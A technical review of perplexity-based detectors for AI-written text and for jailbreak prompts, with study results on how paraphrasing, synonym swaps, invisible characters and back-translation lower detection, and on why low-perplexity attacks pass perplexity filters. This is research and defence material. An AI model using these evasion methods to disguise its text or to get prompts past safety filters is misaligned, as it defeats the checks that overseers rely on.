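# Perplexity as a detection signal: its weaknesses in spotting AI-written text and in filtering jailbreaks

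## What perplexity measures and how two kinds of detector use it

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The lower the value, the more predictable the text was to that model. The measure comes from information theory, and engineers have long used it to compare models by running them on the same text and seeing which has the lower perplexity. Researchers also run a single model on many texts and treat the differences in perplexity as evidence about the texts.

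Detectors of AI-written text treat unusually low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Jailbreak filters treat unusually high perplexity as a sign of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Both use perplexity as a surface statistic, meaning that a program computes it from the form of a text, here the probabilities of its words, without judging what the text says. Much of the appeal is that perplexity takes little computation. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter may add none, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it answers.

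### Tokens, surprisal and the formula

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To score a finished text, a program runs the model along it and records, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

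$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before it.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1, their surprisals in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.30. The average is 1.27, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 3.6. The model predicted the text about as well as if each token had been one of 3.6 equally likely options. Many papers report the average surprisal itself, called log-perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order.

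Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, a short stretch of very strange text can have little effect on the perplexity of a long, ordinary one. If the last token in the four-token text had had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would have jumped from 3.6 to 11.2. The same change to a single token in a 400-token text raises the perplexity by about 1%.

Perplexity also depends on the scoring model, the language model whose probabilities go into the formula, which is often not the model that wrote the text. A scoring model that has seen a lot of German gives German prose a lower perplexity than one that has seen little. A perplexity of 30 therefore means nothing unless we know which model produced it, and a threshold that suits one scoring model will not suit another. The preceding context affects perplexity as well. "York" is close to certain after "New" and very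 improbable after "purple", so removing the opening of a document changes the perplexity of the rest.

### Two thresholds at opposite ends of one scale

Machine text tends to have low perplexity because a program picks each token using the model's own probabilities and usually favours the likely candidates. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) starts from the assumption that most text generators draw from the top of the distribution, a bias that seems necessary for fluent output. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that natural text has a far lower average probability per token than text from beam search, a procedure that looks for highly probable continuations. Human prose seldom stayed in a high-probability stretch for long before turning to a less likely and more informative word. The paper offers the plausible conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious,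 so a text in which every word is as predictable as possible would communicate poorly. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the related explanation that a model learns the collective habits of a huge number of writers, whereas any one writer chooses words to fit a meaning and an occasion.

The tendency still appears in recent tests, but its strength varies widely. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2 and related models to compare the perplexity of human answers with that of answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, a small open model. Machine text had systematically lower perplexity, and the difference gave an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case, here a machine text, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They call the direction of this difference an inversion, but GLTR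 had already assumed it. The gap was much less useful in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), which tested 200 samples from M4, a collection of human and machine texts. Average GPT-2 perplexity was 40.0 for the human texts, with a spread of 19.3, and 30.2 for the machine texts, with a spread of 12.2. If those spreads are standard deviations of roughly bell-shaped distributions, a random human text would have higher perplexity than a random machine text only about two times in three. The machine texts in both studies came from models that were already old by 2026.

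Early adversarial suffixes are at the other end of the scale. An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string that an attacker adds to a request to make a model comply, and the early ones looked like nonsense. The optimiser selects tokens for their effect on the target model's answer, regardless of whether they plausibly follow one another, so most of them are improbable in context. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that perplexity rises immediately when a sequence is not fluent, is ungrammatical or does not follow from what came before.

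A jailbreak filter sets a high perplexity threshold and blocks a prompt if the whole prompt, or any short stretch of it, scores above that threshold. An AI-text detector sets a low threshold and flags text that scores below it. Ordinary human writing falls in the wide range between the two, so people can evade the detector by raising a machine-written essay's perplexity into that range, or evade the filter by lowering an attack prompt's perplexity into it.

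### From word ranks to ratios

GLTR, a tool built by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, helps a human reader judge whether a text is machine-written. It colours each word by its rank among the scoring model's predictions for that position: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Human passages have more red and purple than machine-written ones, which come out mostly green and yellow. In the tests, words from outside the top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in real texts as in generated ones. When 35 students had 90 seconds to pick out the real texts in a set of five, they were right 54% of the time without the colours, barely better than guessing, and 72% of the time with them. Gehrmann and colleagues also tried the same information in automatic classifiers. A classifier using the average probability of the words had an AUROC of 0.71, and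 one using the distribution over the four rank bands had 0.87. The test was small, with 50 articles from each of six sources and GPT-2 as the most capable generator, but it already suggested that averaging token probabilities discards useful information.

They also noted that a text will look different in the tool if it continues from a hidden opening, a limitation that turned out to be central. Five years later, *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) named this the capybara problem. When someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the reply is predictable to anyone who has seen the request. But a detector receives only the reply, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" appear together for no apparent reason, so the perplexity is high. The paper's example, written by GPT-4, had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above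 the average for both human and machine text, and a simple threshold would have classified it as human. The opposite error is just as easy, since a reply to a request to continue "1, 2, 3" has very low perplexity whether a person or a machine writes it.

Raw perplexity thus combines how predictable the subject is without its prompt and how predictable the writer's choices are given the subject. Only the second is much help in identifying authorship. The detectors that followed GLTR are meant to separate the two by comparing a text with a baseline for texts of its kind. These detectors are zero-shot, meaning that they apply a formula to token probabilities and are not trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

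DetectGPT takes its baseline from rewrites of the text itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, started from the hypothesis that a passage sampled from a model sits near a local peak of that model's probability function. Almost any small change to it should then lead downhill, to a less probable passage. A human passage has no reason to sit on a peak, and a small change may make it more probable or less. The test proceeds as follows. A second model, T5, whose task is to fill in blanks, replaces short spans of words until it has masked and refilled about 15% of the passage. It does so about a hundred times, which gives a hundred slightly different versions $\tilde{x}$. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of each version, and the detector takes the difference:

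$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \operatorname{mean}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

A large positive difference suggests that a machine wrote the text, while a difference near zero suggests a person did. Dividing the difference by the spread of the rewrites' log-probabilities improves the result slightly. On fake news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method and 0.77 for the average log-probability.

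Those figures apply when the scoring model is also the model that wrote the text. Mitchell and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they scored with a different model, which is usually the only option for text from commercial systems. The method is also slow, because each rewrite needs its own run of the scoring model.

Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao and colleagues, removes the rewriting. It leaves the passage as it stands and asks, at each position, which other tokens the model might have produced there given the same preceding words. It draws a large number of such alternatives, 10,000 by default, and computes the mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and the standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$ of their log-probabilities. The score is the distance of the actual text from that mean, in standard deviations:

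$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

On news text, scores clustered around 3 for machine passages and around 0 for human ones. Because the preceding words never change, one run of the model gives all the probabilities, and the method took four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours.

A made-up example shows what this adds to perplexity. Suppose that at one position in a text the model spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. Whichever token comes next has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 2.3, which is also the average surprisal for that position, so the choice carries no information about the writer. At another position the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the text contains the unlikely one. Its surprisal is again 2.3, but the average for the position is only 0.33. Both positions affect perplexity equally,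 but in the Fast-DetectGPT score only the second counts as evidence of a human author.

When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, the top of the fraction reduces to the sum of two old statistics, the log-probability of the text and the entropy of the model's predictions (their expected surprisal). On text from five open models, log-probability alone had an average AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50. The combined score had 0.99. A harder test used text from OpenAI's commercial models, which had to be scored with GPT-Neo, a small open model. The AUROCs that Bao and colleagues obtained, averaged over news, stories and biomedical answers, were these:

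| Method | ChatGPT text | GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The middle row shows that, with an unrelated scoring model, DetectGPT did worse than the plain average it was supposed to improve on. A refinement can therefore depend more on the right scoring model than the crude statistic does. One later response was to use commercial models as scorers. *Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to estimate the missing part of a proprietary model's probability distribution so that Fast-DetectGPT can run on it.

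Binoculars meets the capybara problem with two scoring models. The first supplies the ordinary log-perplexity of the text. The detector then computes a quantity that Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity: at each position it takes the full list of next-token probabilities from one model and works out how surprising, on average, tokens drawn from that list would be to the other model. The actual next token plays no part in this, except as context for the positions after it. The score is the ratio

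$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two models, in practice two closely related versions of Falcon-7B. The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's choices would be in this context. An odd subject raises it together with the numerator, and the ratio stays roughly where it was. The capybara passage scored 0.73, clearly below the threshold of 0.901 under which Binoculars reports a machine. DetectGPT got the same passage wrong.

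Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. They also tested it on random tokens, which scored about 1.35 on average, compared with about 1 for human writing, so the detector rated gibberish as more human than actual human writing. This is correct by the method's logic, since a language model would be very unlikely to produce such a string, but it shows that the score has little to do with whether the text makes sense. A random string that a jailbreak filter would block as an attack would therefore pass an AI-text detector with a strongly human score.

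A newer method, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), computes its score from perplexity when the text is shuffled. Independent tests of older methods have given worse results than the original tests, though they need careful interpretation. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Binoculars was right only 50.3% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.217. A score that couldn't separate human from machine text would have an AUROC near 0.5. At 0.217, the score did separate them, but in the reverse of the expected order, and reversing it would give 0.783. Binoculars gives machine text low values, whereas most detectors give it high ones, so the poor result may be partly due to a sign error.

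### What counts as a good detector

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use, such as one at which a school would accuse a third of its honest students. In practice, users need to know the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases the detector flags, and the share of true cases it still catches when that rate is low. The second measure is often reported as the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of true cases caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of innocent cases.

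A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no machine text at a low false positive rate. Suppose a detector scores 2% of human texts as more machine-like than every machine text, and the rest as less machine-like than every machine text. Its AUROC is 0.98, but its detection rate at 1% false positives is zero, because the threshold that flags only 1% of human texts is higher than every machine text's score.

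Real detectors show milder versions of this. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors on unfamiliar tasks, languages and models. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught under 20% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Over the whole collection, a method based on the average log-rank of tokens had an AUROC of 0.78 and Fast-DetectGPT had one of 0.84, but at 1% false positives the first caught 9% of machine texts and the second 49%. Binoculars did best, with an AUROC of 0.85 and 58% caught. The machine texts came from GPT-4o and three small open models, all since superseded, so the percentages are dated, but the reason for preferring the stricter measure still holds. When Tufts and colleagues replaced the scoring models with an old version of GPT-2, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT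 and Binoculars changed a little, while their detection rates at 1% false positives changed much more.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be far too high, depending on how rare the true cases are. Suppose that a jailbreak filter sees 100,000 prompts, of which one in 1,000 is an attack. That makes 100 attacks and 99,900 innocent prompts. Let the filter catch every attack. At 1% false positives it also flags 999 innocent prompts, so 999 of its 1,099 flags are false, or about nine in ten. The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, is

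$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of true cases in the traffic, TPR the share of them that the detector catches and FPR the false-positive rate. AUROC does not contain $\pi$ at all, which is why a good AUROC is compatible with a stream of mostly false alarms.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors that look for signs of compromise in the record of an AI agent's tool use. These detectors don't use perplexity, but the same arithmetic applies to those that do. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would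 raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same error rates, if one session in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 250 false alerts for every true one.

The share of attacks in real traffic is not well known. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, estimates from earlier studies that roughly 8% of queries in real deployments are malicious. At that rate, only about one in ten of the example filter's flags would be false. But the 8% covers all malicious requests, and machine-optimised strings are presumably a small part of it. If a filter can recognise only those strings, a larger share of its flags would probably be false.

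With a much lower false-positive rate, most flags can be correct even when machine-written text is rare. Hans and colleagues evaluated Binoculars at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, because they considered human text wrongly labelled as machine-written the most worrying harm, and 0.01% was the lowest rate they could test reliably with their computing resources. If one text in 1,000 is machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of machine-written texts at that rate produces 90 correct flags and about 10 false ones per 100,000 texts. Binoculars reached that level on ChatGPT output from ordinary use, but Hans and colleagues said they had not tested it against anyone trying to avoid detection.

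## Paraphrasing and word substitution against AI-text detectors

Machine-written text has low perplexity because most of its tokens are likely, and anyone can raise the perplexity by substituting less likely words. Suppose a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 10, or an average surprisal of 2.30. Someone swaps 20 of its words for synonyms, each about a twentieth as probable as the word it replaces. Each swap adds 3 to the surprisal of that word, so the average rises by 0.6 and the perplexity rises from 10 to about 18, while the meaning stays much the same. Swapping synonyms into human text raises its perplexity less, because the author has already chosen some unlikely words, and synonyms for those may be no less probable.

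The baselines in newer detectors don't cancel the effect of an unlikely synonym. An unusual topic raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Binoculars ratio, but an unlikely synonym raises the numerator directly and the denominator only by changing the predictions that follow it. Fast-DetectGPT has the same weakness because the synonym is usually less probable than the alternatives the detector samples for that position.

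When a language model rewrites the whole text, the effect is harder to predict. The rewriter replaces the first model's word choices with its own, and the scoring model may assign those just as high a probability. Perplexity can go up or down depending on the rewriter, which probably explains much of the disagreement between tests of paraphrasing.

### DIPPER and the retrieval defence

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that paraphrases whole paragraphs and takes the surrounding text into account, to test detectors against rewording. They ran it once over texts from three language models and compared detection rates before and after, at a 1% false positive rate. DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 XL's continuations of Wikipedia passages fell from 70.3%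 to 28.7% with the lightest rewriting and to 4.6% with the heaviest. Even among the heaviest rewrites, 94% kept the original meaning, according to an automatic measure calibrated on human paraphrases.

The starting figure of 70.3% came from GPT-2 XL, the weakest of the three generators. On text from OPT-13B, a larger open model, DetectGPT caught only 14.3% before paraphrasing and 0.3% after. On text from GPT-3.5 it caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, so Krishna and colleagues raised the allowed rate to 20%. DetectGPT then caught 26.5% before paraphrasing and 4.5% after. It was thus close to useless on the best generator of the time even before paraphrasing. The most resilient method was watermarking, in which a generator adds a statistical pattern to its word choices. Paraphrasing reduced its detection rate on GPT-2 XL text from 100% to 57.2%.

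By contrast, RankGen, a model that rates how well a passage continues a prompt, flagged 28.5% of the heaviest rewrites but only 13.5% of the original GPT-2 XL texts. Krishna and colleagues attributed this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations, and they didn't recommend RankGen as a detector. Still, the result was an early sign that a paraphraser can leave its own traces in the text.

Krishna and colleagues proposed detecting AI-written text by searching a store of past model output instead of measuring token probabilities. The company that runs the model stores everything the model generates and flags a suspect text if its content is close enough to that of a stored passage. Paraphrasing changes the token probabilities but keeps most of the content, so the search can still match a paraphrase to its source. In stores of 15 million generated passages, it detected 97.3% of paraphrases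 of book-like text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text, at a 1% false positive rate. A standard keyword search worked better than a neural measure of meaning, so DIPPER must leave many distinctive words unchanged.

The proof of limits by Sadasivan and colleagues doesn't apply to retrieval, because retrieval's accuracy doesn't depend on how human a text looks. But retrieval has practical limits. Only the company that owns the store can run the search, so it can't detect text from open models on people's own computers, and letting outsiders query the store could expose what other users had the model write. The search needs about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20 it caught under a quarter of paraphrases. As the store grew from 1 million passages to 15 million, the detection rate on Wikipedia-like text fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. Krishna and colleagues note that a popular service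 may handle millions of queries a day, so 15 million passages might be only a few days' output.

### Editing the human texts too

Tests of paraphrasing usually compare rewritten machine text with untouched human text. But people run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools, and copying text between programs can leave invisible characters in it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore applied the same edits to human and machine texts and scored the two against each other.

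The study used 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. RAID comes with eleven kinds of edit, including paraphrasing by DIPPER and spelling changes. DetectRL comes with six, and the study added a seventh. Seven of the nine detectors were zero-shot: Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT with three different scoring models, Lastde, which treats the token probabilities as a time series, and the plain averages of log-probability and log-rank. The other two were classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. One of them, RADAR, was trained in competition with a paraphraser, and the other is a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT answers.

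For each detector, Shill and Nandi used half of the unaltered human texts to find the threshold that flagged 1% of them. On the other half these thresholds flagged 1.1% in RAID and 0.9% in DetectRL, so the calibration was sound. They then kept the thresholds fixed and computed two versions of AUROC for each edit $a$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_1(a) = \mathrm{AUROC}(S(H), S(M_a))$$

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_2(a) = \mathrm{AUROC}(S(H_a), S(M_a))$$

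Here $S$ is the detector's score, $H$ is the set of unaltered human texts, and $H_a$ and $M_a$ are the sets of edited human and machine texts. The first version is the usual one-sided test.

In 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit, the edit appeared to help the detector by raising its one-sided AUROC, and 31 of these increases were significant. None of these combinations showed a significant gain in the two-sided test. The edits had also moved the human texts towards the machine end of the scale, which the one-sided test does not measure.

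DIPPER produced some of the oddest results. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives that Shill and Nandi measured on RAID, for six of the nine detectors:

| Detector | Unaltered | After DIPPER | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Lastde | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average log-probability | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
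| RADAR (trained) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All nine detectors caught fewer machine-written texts after DIPPER paraphrased them, yet the one-sided AUROC rose for five of the nine. For Binoculars, it rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Both changes were statistically significant, though the fall in detection rate could be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points.

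This can happen because AUROC also reflects how the missed machine texts rank against human ones, which the detection rate ignores. A machine text above the threshold outscores at least about 99% of human texts. From that and the published figures, we can estimate how the missed texts ranked. Before the rewriting, Binoculars missed 26% of the machine texts, and an AUROC of 0.854 implies that those outscored only about 45% of human texts on average, so they looked slightly more human than the human texts did. Afterwards it missed 32%, but the missed texts now outscored about 81% of human texts. DIPPER had narrowed the spread of the machine scores. It moved the most human-looking texts most of the way up to the threshold, which raises AUROC a great deal without changing the detection rate, and it moved some texts from above the threshold to below it. Shill and Nandi's explanation is that the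 paraphraser overlays its own signature on whatever it rewrites.

Human texts also showed this signature after DIPPER rewrote them. Binoculars flagged 14% of them, and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. These flags are arguably correct, because the detectors work from word choice and DIPPER chose the words, even though a person supplied the content. A student who had used such a tool to tidy up an essay would probably consider them false alarms.

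### Synonym swaps

Synonym substitution is a cruder edit than paraphrasing, but it lowered the detection rates of zero-shot detectors far more. Binoculars' rate dropped from 0.74 to 0.30. The substitution changed about a fifth of the words in a typical RAID text and, by an automatic measure, kept the meaning slightly better than the paraphraser DIPPER, which changed the word at nearly every position.

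The shifts in score fit the explanation that machine text has more predictability to lose. If the distance between the average human and the average machine text is one unit, the swaps moved Binoculars scores towards the human end by 0.74 units for machine texts and 0.30 for human texts. The difference was much smaller for the average log-probability, at 0.93 units against 0.77. The swaps caused almost no false alarms, because they made human texts look more human too.

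Earlier work on RAID also suggests that synonym swaps hurt Binoculars more than paraphrasing does. The original paper, *RAID* (2024), found that Binoculars and similar detectors degraded by as much as 36.1% after synonym swaps. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reran the published tests of Binoculars at a 5% false-positive rate and nearly matched the original results, with 80.8% detection after paraphrasing and 43.6% after synonym swaps. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) measured AUROC only at false-positive rates of up to 1%, where a score of about 0.5 means guessing. On RAID's news articles, Binoculars scored 0.839 after paraphrasing and 0.499 after synonym swaps. On its Reddit posts the gap was smaller, 0.609 against 0.500, mainly because paraphrasing did more harm there.

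Shill and Nandi say that the swaps barely affected the trained detectors, which respond to style and vocabulary more than to token probabilities. The AUROC results on RAID support this, with a drop of 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for RoBERTa. But both detectors had low detection rates even before the swaps. Binoculars caught 30% of machine texts after the swaps, more than either trained detector caught in unaltered text. The trained detectors were also less resilient on DetectRL, whose own version of word substitution cut RADAR's detection rate from 0.41 to 0.28 and RoBERTa's from 0.17 to 0.02. These results are weak evidence that training protects against rewording, because a detector that already misses most machine text has few detections to lose.

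### Invisible characters and short texts

Shill and Nandi tested some edits that readers can't see, such as inserting zero-width characters. A language model receives these characters as tokens, and they break up the words around them. The average log-probability detector flagged 98% of the human texts from RAID with these characters inserted, average log-rank flagged 81%, and Binoculars flagged 62%. In DetectRL, both average-based detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts. This is probably because the scoring model predicts the character with near certainty once it has recurred many times, which lowers the perplexity of human and AI text alike.

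This failure looked like a success in the one-sided test, where only the machine texts contained the hidden characters. On RAID, the AUROC of the average log-probability rose from 0.752 to 0.996 in that test, but it was 0.576 when the human texts contained the characters too.

Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 2% of the altered human texts in RAID as machine-written when it used GPT-Neo as its scoring model. It flagged 99.9% with the larger pair of Falcon models that its reference implementation uses by default, even though that version was the better detector on clean text. The trained detectors missed machine text instead. Neither RADAR nor RoBERTa caught any machine text in RAID that contained the hidden characters, and extra spaces between words lowered RoBERTa's detection rate from 0.23 to zero.

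Shill and Nandi repaired this damage with a simple cleaning step that deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike letters with the Latin letters they imitate, and converts the text to a standard encoding. It restored 97% of the zero-width texts exactly and cut the false-positive rate of the average log-probability from 98.5% to 1.0%. After they added a rule that reduces repeated spaces to one, every detector returned to at least 90% of its normal detection level on the spaced-out texts.

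More thorough cleaning gave worse results. A table of 47 look-alike letters changed about 3% of unaltered RAID texts, but the full Unicode list of 1,861 changed 15% and raised the false-positive rate of four detectors. The tests covered only English. In Persian and Hindi, invisible joining characters are part of normal spelling, so a filter for those languages couldn't just delete them all. Cleaning also can't undo a synonym swap, because the new word is as legitimate as the old one and nothing in the text shows which word it replaced.

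Detectors can fail on short texts even when no one has tampered with the wording. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 0.72 to 0.32, while its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Binoculars remained stable. RADAR's detection rate seemed to improve, from 0.24 to 0.74, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. At that rate, a school that used RADAR on short exam answers would wrongly flag most of its honest students. RADAR, the trained detector, was therefore more dangerous here than the zero-shot detectors, whose errors were mainly missed machine text.

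### Repeated and commercial rewriting

If one pass of a paraphraser leaves a signature, several passes might be expected to leave a stronger one, or else to carry the text further from its origin. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, tested this with about 16,000 human sentences and machine counterparts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer generator than those in RAID or DetectRL. A mix of paraphrasing models, DIPPER among them, rewrote the machine sentences up to three times. The detectors then had to tell machine sentences from human ones, with these AUROCs:

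| Detector | Machine sentences, unaltered | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.579 | 0.428 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Binoculars ended up below 0.5, meaning it rated the rewritten machine sentences as more human than the human ones. The perplexities were consistent with this. Under GPT-2 XL, the unaltered machine sentences had the lowest perplexity of any group, 77.84, while the human and repeatedly rewritten sentences had higher values, up to 109.32.

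Single sentences are a very hard test for a statistic that averages over tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught only 2.9% of the machine-written sentences before rewriting and 0.9% after. RADAR's AUROC changed little, but it caught only about 6% of the sentences both before and after.

Most of the loss also probably came from the first rewrite rather than the later ones. Zha and colleagues tested whether the detectors could tell sentences rewritten once from sentences rewritten three times, and every detector scored close to 0.5. If the second and third rewrites had changed the sentences' scores much more, the detectors could have separated the two groups.

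In another of their tasks, the detectors received machine-paraphrased sentences and had to tell whether a person or a machine had written the originals. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT performed at chance, and RADAR reached only 0.633. After paraphrasing, the scores depend mostly on the paraphraser, which fits the idea that paraphrasers leave a signature.

Shill and Nandi ran into the same obstacle when they tried to use paraphrasing as a defence. They reasoned that someone who crafts a text to evade a detector can't control how a paraphraser will reword it, so a detector might paraphrase each suspect text five times and score the results. With this defence, the gap between the average Fast-DetectGPT scores of machine and human texts shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. They contrast this with *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase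 Inversion* (2024), which raised the AUROC of Binoculars on paraphrased Reddit posts from 0.77 to 0.89. But paraphrase inversion uses a model trained to reconstruct the wording from before the paraphrase, and applies it only to texts that look paraphrased, whereas Shill and Nandi's defence adds another layer of paraphrase.

In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) tested GPTinf, one of the commercial rewriting tools marketed as a way to get text past detectors. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. Binoculars' score fell from 0.750 to 0.553, and the score of a RoBERTa classifier they had trained fell from 0.759 to 0.659. The best combination of methods, which added features such as sentence length, fell from 0.806 to 0.672.

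It is plausible that rewriting lowered the detectors' F1 scores, but the size of the drops is uncertain. Shportko and Verbitsky had to paste texts into the tool by hand, so the scores after rewriting come from only 402 texts, half of them human, while the scores before it come from about 73,000. F1 changes with the share of machine texts in a test set, so part of each drop may be due to the change of set. None of the differences between detectors after rewriting met the study's own threshold for statistical significance, so the results don't establish that RoBERTa resisted the tool better than Binoculars. In a set that is half machine text, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.667, and even the best combination did almost no better than that.

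### Does ordinary paraphrase still work?

Shill and Nandi conclude that DIPPER no longer evades most detectors. They say that GPTinf, repeated paraphrasing and rewriters trained on detectors' own scores still do, and argue that only "incidental" paraphrasing has stopped working. The evidence partly supports them. A single pass of DIPPER nearly eliminated detection by DetectGPT in 2023 but lowered Binoculars' detection rate by only 6 points in 2026. The difference is probably due to what the two detectors measure. DetectGPT tests whether a text is at a local peak in probability, and almost any rewriting moves it off that peak. Binoculars tests whether the text is about as predictable as a machine's own word choices, and DIPPER's output largely still is.

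But DIPPER is a poor example of incidental paraphrasing, since Krishna and colleagues designed it with the evasion of detectors in mind. And in Shill and Nandi's own results, an ordinary form of rewriting was devastating. DetectRL includes machine texts that a program has translated into another language and back. It also includes texts that a language model has polished for fluency. The detection rates at 1% false positives were as follows:

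| Detector | Unaltered | DIPPER | Polishing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average log-probability | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Here DIPPER made the machine texts easier for Binoculars to catch, even at the strict threshold, while back-translation hid nearly all of them from it. Someone who writes with a chatbot in one language and publishes in another might similarly evade detection without meaning to. RADAR caught as many back-translated machine texts as unaltered ones, but it also flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts.

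Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found a similar split on Reddit comments. DIPPER raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.83, but paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose chatbot model, lowered it to 0.68. They also tested a detector that compares a text's writing style with 100 samples from the original model. Its AUROC was 0.98 before paraphrasing, 0.99 after GPT-4o-mini and 0.89 after DIPPER. Binoculars had no such samples to work from, but a control detector that used them to compare meaning instead of style stayed between 0.72 and 0.75. Style seems to survive rewording that changes the token probabilities, at least when the user already suspects a particular model and has samples of its output.

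A rewriter's effect on predictability explains these results better than whether it was built for evasion. On DetectRL, the one-sided AUROC of the average log-probability was 0.91 for unaltered text and 0.92 after DIPPER, so DIPPER's wording was about as predictable as the original. After back-translation, the AUROC was 0.25. Back-translated machine text was therefore less predictable than unaltered human text in about three out of four comparisons, so a detector that looks for predictable text does worse than chance.

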